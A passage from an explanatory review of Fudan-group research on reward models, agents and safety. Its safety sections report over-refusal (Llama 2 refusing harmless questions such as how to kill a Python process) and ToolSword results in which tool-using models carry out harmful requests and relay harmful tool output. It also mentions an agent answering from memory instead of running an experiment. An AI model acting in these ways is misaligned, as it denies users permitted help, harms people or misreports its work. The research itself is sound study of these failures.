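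MetaRM also beat ordinary PPO, winning 54% of comparisons on harmful prompts and losing 15%. The group used MetaRM's best round for this comparison, which favours MetaRM. The group describes its evaluation as incomplete and not very rigorous, and notes that it tested only one model size and collected no new preference data.

### The RMB benchmark

Part II tested reward models mainly on data like their training data. The group then published a broader test, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), with Gui, Zhang and Huang as the last three authors. *RMB* has about 3,200 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, covering 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models of varying ability wrote the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have and then scored every answer on a five-point scale. The group used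 these scores to form over 18,000 preference pairs. It left out pairs with a score gap of 2.5 or more because they would be too easy.

Some harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a dangerous answer, while others contain two harmless answers, one of which is better. For example, a flat refusal may suit a request for help with a violent crime, but someone who mentions self-harm also needs compassion.

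RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which a reward model is given one winning answer and several losing ones and passes only if it ranks the winner above all of them. With three losers, a reward model that gets 80% of individual comparisons right would pass about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because they all involve the same winner, but scores still fell by an average of 17.5% from the pairwise test to the best-of-N test. The best-of-N test is closer to how developers use a reward model to pick one answer from many.

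On the 2024 leaderboard, now mostly of historical interest, GPT-4o came first with 73.8% overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on helpfulness. Both are generative reward models, which are language models that output their judgments in words. The reward models described so far are discriminative and output only a score. All the models were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance.

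Zhou and colleagues also ranked the top ten reward models on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. They see this as evidence of a trade-off, since the safest answer is often a refusal, which is unhelpful. But ten models are too few to be confident of a correlation this size. The published scores for all 19 models on the leaderboard give a positive rank correlation of about 0.67, because the weakest models were poor at both. Any trade-off appears only among the stronger models.

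### Whether the scores predict better policies

A benchmark for reward models is useful only if models that score higher on it produce better policies. To check this for RMB, the group had each discriminative reward model choose the best of five answers to prompts from three other benchmarks, and measured how good the chosen answers were. RMB's ranking of the reward models matched these results better than the ranking from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). RMB's best-of-N test generally matched them better than its pairwise test did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF.

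RMB's check has an important gap, which its authors acknowledge. They tested how well reward models choose between finished answers, but did not train any policies with PPO, because it was slow and unstable. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, did both. Their benchmark, also from Ai2, asks a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four in most of its tests. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-N sampling, but the results with PPO were very different. The team used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had an average score of 54.1 on a set of standard tasks before PPO. Four of them show the pattern:

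| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 score | Task average, best of 16 answers | Task average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The two task averages can't be compared because they cover different sets of tasks. The Llama-based reward model had the highest benchmark score and best-of-N result, but it barely improved the policy with PPO. The second and third reward models, built from the same model as the policy, worked almost equally well despite an 18-point gap in benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage, and that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

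These results support only part of what the Fudan group claimed. A very bad reward model does ruin the policy, but raising accuracy beyond a moderate level brought no further gain. RMB's success at predicting best-of-N results is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts PPO results.

### What current scores mean

RMB is still in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* includes it among five standard benchmarks. Scores have risen since 2024. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one model to write a short list of criteria for each prompt and another to judge the answers against that list. Their 14-billion-parameter version gets 84.4% of RMB's pairs right, compared with about 62% to 80% for the older reward models in their comparison.

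That score needs careful interpretation because GPT-4 produced RMB's labels. When Zhou and colleagues had three people judge a sample of 200 pairs, they agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A reward model that copied those people exactly would therefore score below 80%, and a higher score probably reflects, in part, agreement with GPT-4's preferences. The group also gave more weight to pairs on which repeated votes by two large language models agreed, but this did not make RMB better at predicting downstream results.

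The best-of-N test is still much harder than the pairwise test. One version of the reward model in *RM-OPD* (2026) gets 73.9% of RMB's safety pairs right but passes only 56.0% of the best-of-N safety tests. On RewardBench 2, the top score in Malik and colleagues' table was 84.1%, and the best model in *Skill-RM* (2026) reached 85.0%. *UXBench Pro* (2026) objects that neither benchmark tests whether a reward model captures what different users want.

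### Comparing policies instead of judging answers

Zhang, Gui and Huang also co-wrote *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces POLAR, a newer approach developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan. The researchers argue that labelled preferences are too scarce and subjective to train a reward model that works on unfamiliar tasks. They first train the reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, which requires no human labels. For each prompt, the reward model is given three answers, two from one language model and one from another, and learns to score the matching pair higher than a mismatched pair.

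People then rank three answers to each prompt in a smaller dataset. The best answer becomes a reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst one. During PPO, the reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a reference answer from a person or a strong language model. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this method therefore needs a good answer to every training prompt.

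Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on RMB's questions, but they gave the reward models the top-ranked answer as a reference and asked which of the next two was better, so the results can't be compared with other RMB scores. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model.

The team also used POLAR for PPO. A Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.4 on 20 benchmarks before PPO and 56.3 after PPO with POLAR. With the best competing reward model, which was about ten times as large as POLAR, it reached 49.6. The competing models did not see the reference answers during PPO, which gave POLAR an advantage. To separate the effect of the references from that of the rest of the method, the team trained another policy, InternLM3, with different versions of the 7-billion-parameter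 reward model. Its average was 56.5 before PPO. It rose to 59.7 with a traditional reward model trained on the same human rankings, to 60.8 when that model also had references, and to 63.2 with the full method. Directly training the policy to imitate the reference answers brought no improvement.

As Part I had found with its 200-step reward model, the tests showed that preference accuracy was not a reliable guide to how well a reward model worked for PPO. POLAR's 1.8-billion-parameter version predicted preferences about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one, but the Llama policy trained with it averaged 52.7, compared with 56.3 for the policy trained with the larger version. Leaving out the first stage of training also barely reduced preference accuracy but made the reward model clearly worse for PPO.

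## Agents, reasoning and safety tests

Besides reward models, the group studied agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field and proposed a general design. Zhiheng Xi is the first author of the survey and four later papers described below, and Zhang is a corresponding author of all but one of the five.

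The survey divides an agent into three parts:

- **Brain.** A large language model stores knowledge and memories, reasons, and makes plans.
- **Perception.** This part brings in information from outside, such as text, images and sound, and perhaps one day touch and smell.
- **Action.** The agent writes text, uses software tools, or moves a robot or a simulated body.

In the survey's picture of a future society, one agent orders dishes and another plans and cooks the meal. The cooking agent would look at the ingredients (perception), choose the next step (brain) and carry it out (action), which changes what it sees next.

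The authors also discuss societies of agents. They ask whether agents behave like people or have personalities, and what social patterns appear when researchers put them together in text worlds, virtual sandboxes or physical settings. They hope these simulations can offer lessons for human society, but warn of their ethical and social risks. The other risks they name are untrustworthy behavior, misuse, attacks that fool an agent with altered inputs, unemployment, and a threat to humanity's well-being.

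The account of the agent's brain is the most outdated part. The authors treat a language model as a ready-made starting point, and developers in 2023 mostly turned one into an agent by writing prompts for it. In later papers, the group trains the model itself by trial and error on the tasks it will perform. A separate perception module also matters less now that leading models take in images directly. The list of risks has held up better. Within months, the group tested models with tools and found that they failed in several of the ways listed.

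### Rewards that a program can check

Learning by trial and error requires a reward, and learned reward models have the weaknesses described above. In mathematics and programming, a program can supply the reward instead, by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the code on tests. But this reward comes only at the end, so if a model gets a ten-step problem wrong, it doesn't show which step was at fault. Skilled annotators could grade every step, but this is expensive.

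In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a method called R³ to get around this problem, which needs one correct solution to each training problem. Suppose Mei buys four pens at 3 yuan each, pays with a 20-yuan note and spends half her change on a snack. The question is how much she has left. The solution has three steps: the pens cost 12 yuan, the change is 8 yuan, and half of that is 4 yuan.

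Training starts near the end of the solution. The model is given the question and the first two steps, writes the last step, and gets a reward of 1 if its answer is 4. Any mistake must be in that last step. Next, the model is given only the question and the first step, so it also has to work out the change. It can already halve the change reliably, so a wrong answer probably means it got the change wrong. Finally, it is given only the question. The reward guides each step this way, even though the program checks only the final answer.

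This also makes success more common early on. If the model gets each step of a three-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem one time in eight, but succeeds one time in two when only the last step is left.

When the group moved the starting point back through each solution in strict stages, performance dropped at each change of stage, possibly because the model had overfitted to the easier stage. The final version of R³ therefore mixes the starting points, usually five or six per solution, throughout training. It uses PPO with a KL penalty.

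With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, R³ averaged 65.6% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 60.2% for supervised fine-tuning. It scored 50.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 44.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But this advantage depended on the KL coefficient and on the partial credit that R³ gives for a wrong answer that is a number. When the group raised or lowered either one, the GSM8K score fell to between 44.1% and 46.6%.

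*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to programming. The model gets a problem and the beginning of a correct program, and writes the rest. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves earlier, until the model has to write the whole program. The starting points are at conditional statements, where a program can take different paths, because each one adds another chance to go wrong. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it doesn't compile.

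StepCoder also masks the tokens of any code that the tests never run, so they have no effect on the training update. Suppose a program handles negative numbers in a separate branch, but the tests use only positive ones. The program could pass even if that branch were wrong, and ordinary PPO would then make the wrong code more likely. In one example from the training data, a test ran only 75% of the code.

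The group tested StepCoder on APPS+, its cleaned-up version of an existing set of programming problems, using a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters. The model solved 29.2% of the problems on the first attempt before reinforcement learning, 31.7% after ordinary PPO and 36.1% after StepCoder. With only StepCoder's curriculum it solved 35.5%, and with only its masking 34.6%. After full StepCoder training, it solved only 8.6% of the hardest problems. Checking answers by running tests is also imperfect, because APPS+ has about three tests per problem and a wrong program can pass them all.

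### Training a model to criticise reasoning

Another way to find the faulty step is to train a second model to look for it. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) pairs an actor that solves problems with a critique model that comments on each step.

In one example, the question is how many positive whole numbers x make x² + 4x + 4 less than 20. The actor correctly turns the left side into (x + 2)² but changes the 20 to 16, and gets 5. The critique model marks the first step as correct and the second as wrong, and explains that the limit should still be 20. The actor tries again and gets 2, which is right.

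To train the critique model, the group needed many wrong solutions paired with good critiques. It got the solutions by sampling from a model, by making a correct solution more random from a chosen step onward, and by asking a model to insert a particular mistake. GPT-4o then wrote the critiques, often with hints about where the mistake was. The group had the actor revise its solution ten times using each critique and kept the critiques with a success rate of at least 30%, which left 76,321.

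The actor, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored 54.8% on GSM8K without help and 63.3% with a critique model of the same size. On MATH, a harder set of problems, its score rose from 17.2% to 24.3%. A 70-billion-parameter critique model raised the two scores to 76.9% and 33.9%, fairly close to the results with GPT-4o as the critic.

Critiques helped even more during training. In ordinary self-improvement, a model learns from its own correct solutions, which are mostly to easy problems, so it gets less and less practice on hard ones. The group had the critique model comment on the wrong solutions and added the successful revisions to the training data. The actor then scored 75.5% on GSM8K without help at test time, compared with 64.6% after ordinary self-improvement. On MATH, the scores were 31.3% and 20.2%. Adding the critique model at test time barely improved accuracy further.

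The group presents this as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check. The evidence for that is limited. The critiques came from GPT-4o, which was much stronger than the actor, and the group filtered them using problems with known answers. Neither a stronger model nor known answers would be available for work beyond the ability of any existing supervisor.

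### AgentGym and learning by doing

An agent may take twenty actions to complete a task and see a new result after each. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is a shared platform for training agents on such tasks. It has 14 environments with 89 types of task, including shopping on a simulated website, household chores in a text world, science experiments, Wordle and looking up the weather. Each environment runs as a separate service with a common format, so the same agent can work in all of them.

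In the training method, AgentEvol, the agent first learns by imitating 6,130 records of successfully completed tasks, which came from people and strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. It then attempts a wider range of tasks by itself. The method discards the failures, adds the successes to the original records, and fine-tunes the starting agent on the combined set. The improved agent then attempts the tasks again, and the group repeats this cycle four times.

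The group compared AgentEvol with an agent trained only by imitation, on a larger set of 14,485 records. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, AgentEvol did better in seven of the eleven environments tested, equally well in one and worse in three. On household chores, for instance, it scored 88.0%, compared with 83.0% for imitation. But on the science experiments it scored 38.0, compared with 74.5 for imitation, and on Wordle it did not improve from its initial 12%, while imitation reached 36%. When an agent rarely succeeds, a method that learns only from success has little to learn from, and good examples help more.

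*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with ByteDance, drops the imitation stage and trains agents by reinforcement learning from the start. The main difficulty was deciding how many turns to allow. On a search task, agents allowed up to ten turns improved quickly before their performance collapsed, while those limited to five improved steadily and then plateaued. The group's solution, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it during training, so the agent learns simple tasks before it can take many turns.

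The table shows scores for Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and for OpenAI's o3, a much stronger commercial model of the time:

| Environment | Qwen before training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After ScalingInter-RL | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (WebArena) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
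| Moving around a grid (BabyAI) | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and ScalingInter-RL added between 2 and 6.5 points. The WebArena scores are consistent with a test of 50 tasks, in which case the 4-point difference there is only two tasks. The gains were largest in simulated worlds with clear rules and smaller on websites and search, where feedback is messier.

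The comparison with o3 also favors the trained model, because it had practised in the same environments. The authors say that their agents do well on familiar kinds of task but that adapting to new environments and tools remains a challenge. On websites, the agents still clicked and scrolled needlessly after reaching the right page, and in one science task an agent that ran into trouble answered from memory instead of doing the experiment.

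### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Training a model for one task can make it worse at others, as when C-Eval scores fell after PPO. StepCoder reports a clearer case, in which supervised fine-tuning on APPS+ barely improved the DeepSeek model's score on APPS+ and cut its score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 78.0% to 55.5%. Models trained on the same problems with reinforcement learning scored between 76.8% and 78.7% on HumanEval.

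The group's LoRAMoE method tries to protect what a model knows about the world during supervised fine-tuning. It freezes the original parameters and trains small add-ons called low-rank adapters. A layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million of them, while an adapter made of two narrow tables, each 4,096 × 8, has only about 66,000. LoRAMoE adds several adapters, or "experts", to a layer, and a small router decides how much each one contributes:

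output = W·x + g₁·B₁A₁·x + g₂·B₂A₂·x + …

Here x is the layer's input, W the frozen table, each BA pair an adapter, or "expert", and each g the weight the router gives to an expert. Even with W frozen, the experts can outweigh its contribution. Training therefore steers some experts towards questions about world knowledge and others towards the remaining tasks, so that learning to summarise, for example, interferes less with recalling facts. In the group's experiments, this largely preserved the model's world knowledge as the amount of fine-tuning data grew, while performance on the other tasks improved.

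The group's related work includes TRACE, a benchmark that measures what a model loses as it learns a series of tasks. O-LoRA gives each new task an adapter that changes the model in directions unrelated to those of earlier tasks. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* identifies a small core of parameters whose removal damages a model's performance across many languages.

### When models use tools

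A model with tools can do more than produce bad text. It can delete files or install a virus. *ToolSword* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 440 cases covering three stages of tool use. At the input stage, users make harmful requests, either openly or in disguise. At the execution stage, some tools have misleading names, and others have descriptions that warn of danger. At the output stage, tools return harmful text, errors or contradictions. The researchers judged the results by hand and gave people the same tests.

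The main finding was that models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary conversation often carry them out when they have tools. GPT-4 failed to refuse 63.6% of the openly harmful requests and the models averaged 62.6%, while people missed 3.6%. RLHF may partly explain this, since it mostly taught these models to refuse in conversations, and a request that calls for a tool looks different from its training examples.

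The models did even worse at the later stages. When the researchers swapped tools' names but left their functions unchanged, the models chose the wrong tool 94.5% of the time, while people made no mistakes. When a tool's description warned of a danger, the models still used it in 81.8% of cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer all of the test's common-sense questions correctly on their own, but whenever a tool returned wrong or conflicting answers, they passed on the bad information.

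A low failure rate did not always mean that a model was careful. ChatGLM3, the smallest model, repeated harmful text from tools less often than most, but mainly because it tended to stop working after the tool replied. It recognised the text as dangerous in only 1.8% of cases. The failure rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail, because they describe models from 2023 and early 2024 and most scenarios had only 55 cases. ToolSword tests each stage separately and offers no defence.

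Two other benchmarks from the group cover tool use more generally. RoTBench measures how well models handle noise such as altered tool names, and ToolEyes assesses their abilities in realistic situations. EasyJailbreak is a framework for testing safeguards in general. Another paper treats safety training as a two-player game in which one model learns to write prompts that expose weaknesses and the other learns to respond better.

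### Refusing harmless questions

Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. Llama 2 refuses to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Shi, Wang and colleagues investigated why in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 write harmless questions containing words that sound harmful, checked them by hand, and kept 300 as a test. The three Llama 2 models refused between 46% and 57% of the questions, GPT-4 refused 15%, and Mistral refused 7%. The paper's introduction gives a refusal rate above 60% for all seven models tested, which doesn't match these results.

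The researchers then measured how strongly individual words influenced a model's decision about whether a question was safe. The word "kill" had about as much influence in a question about killing a process as in one about killing a person. A film-review classifier that looks for the word "not" has the same weakness. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that stressed safety increased this influence.

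The group used that last result to build a remedy that needs no training, called Self-Contrastive Decoding. For each token, the model calculates its scores for the possible next words twice, with and without the safety prompt. The difference shows which words the prompt encourages, mainly those that begin a refusal, and the method subtracts a multiple of it:

new score = score with prompt − α × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

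Suppose "Sorry" scores 3 with the safety prompt and 1 without it, while "Sure" scores 1 with it and 1.5 without it. With α at 1, the scores are those without the prompt. With α at 2, "Sorry" drops to −1 and "Sure" rises to 2, so the model is much more likely to help. In the reported tests, refusals fell by 20% on average, with almost no effect on safety. But the method works against refusals in general, without distinguishing mistaken ones from justified ones, so a large α could also weaken the refusals that people want. Linear Alignment, another method from the group, likewise adjusts a model's output towards a stated preference without training the model.

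Later research has looked beyond single words. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025) describes over-refusal as a mistake near the boundary a model draws between safe and unsafe requests, where it can also mistake harmful requests for safe ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) notes that research attributing over-refusal to a model's attention to harmful words has treated the problem separately from the model's ability to stay safe. It looks for the difference between harmless and malicious requests in the model's internal representations. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (September 2026) proposes another remedy.
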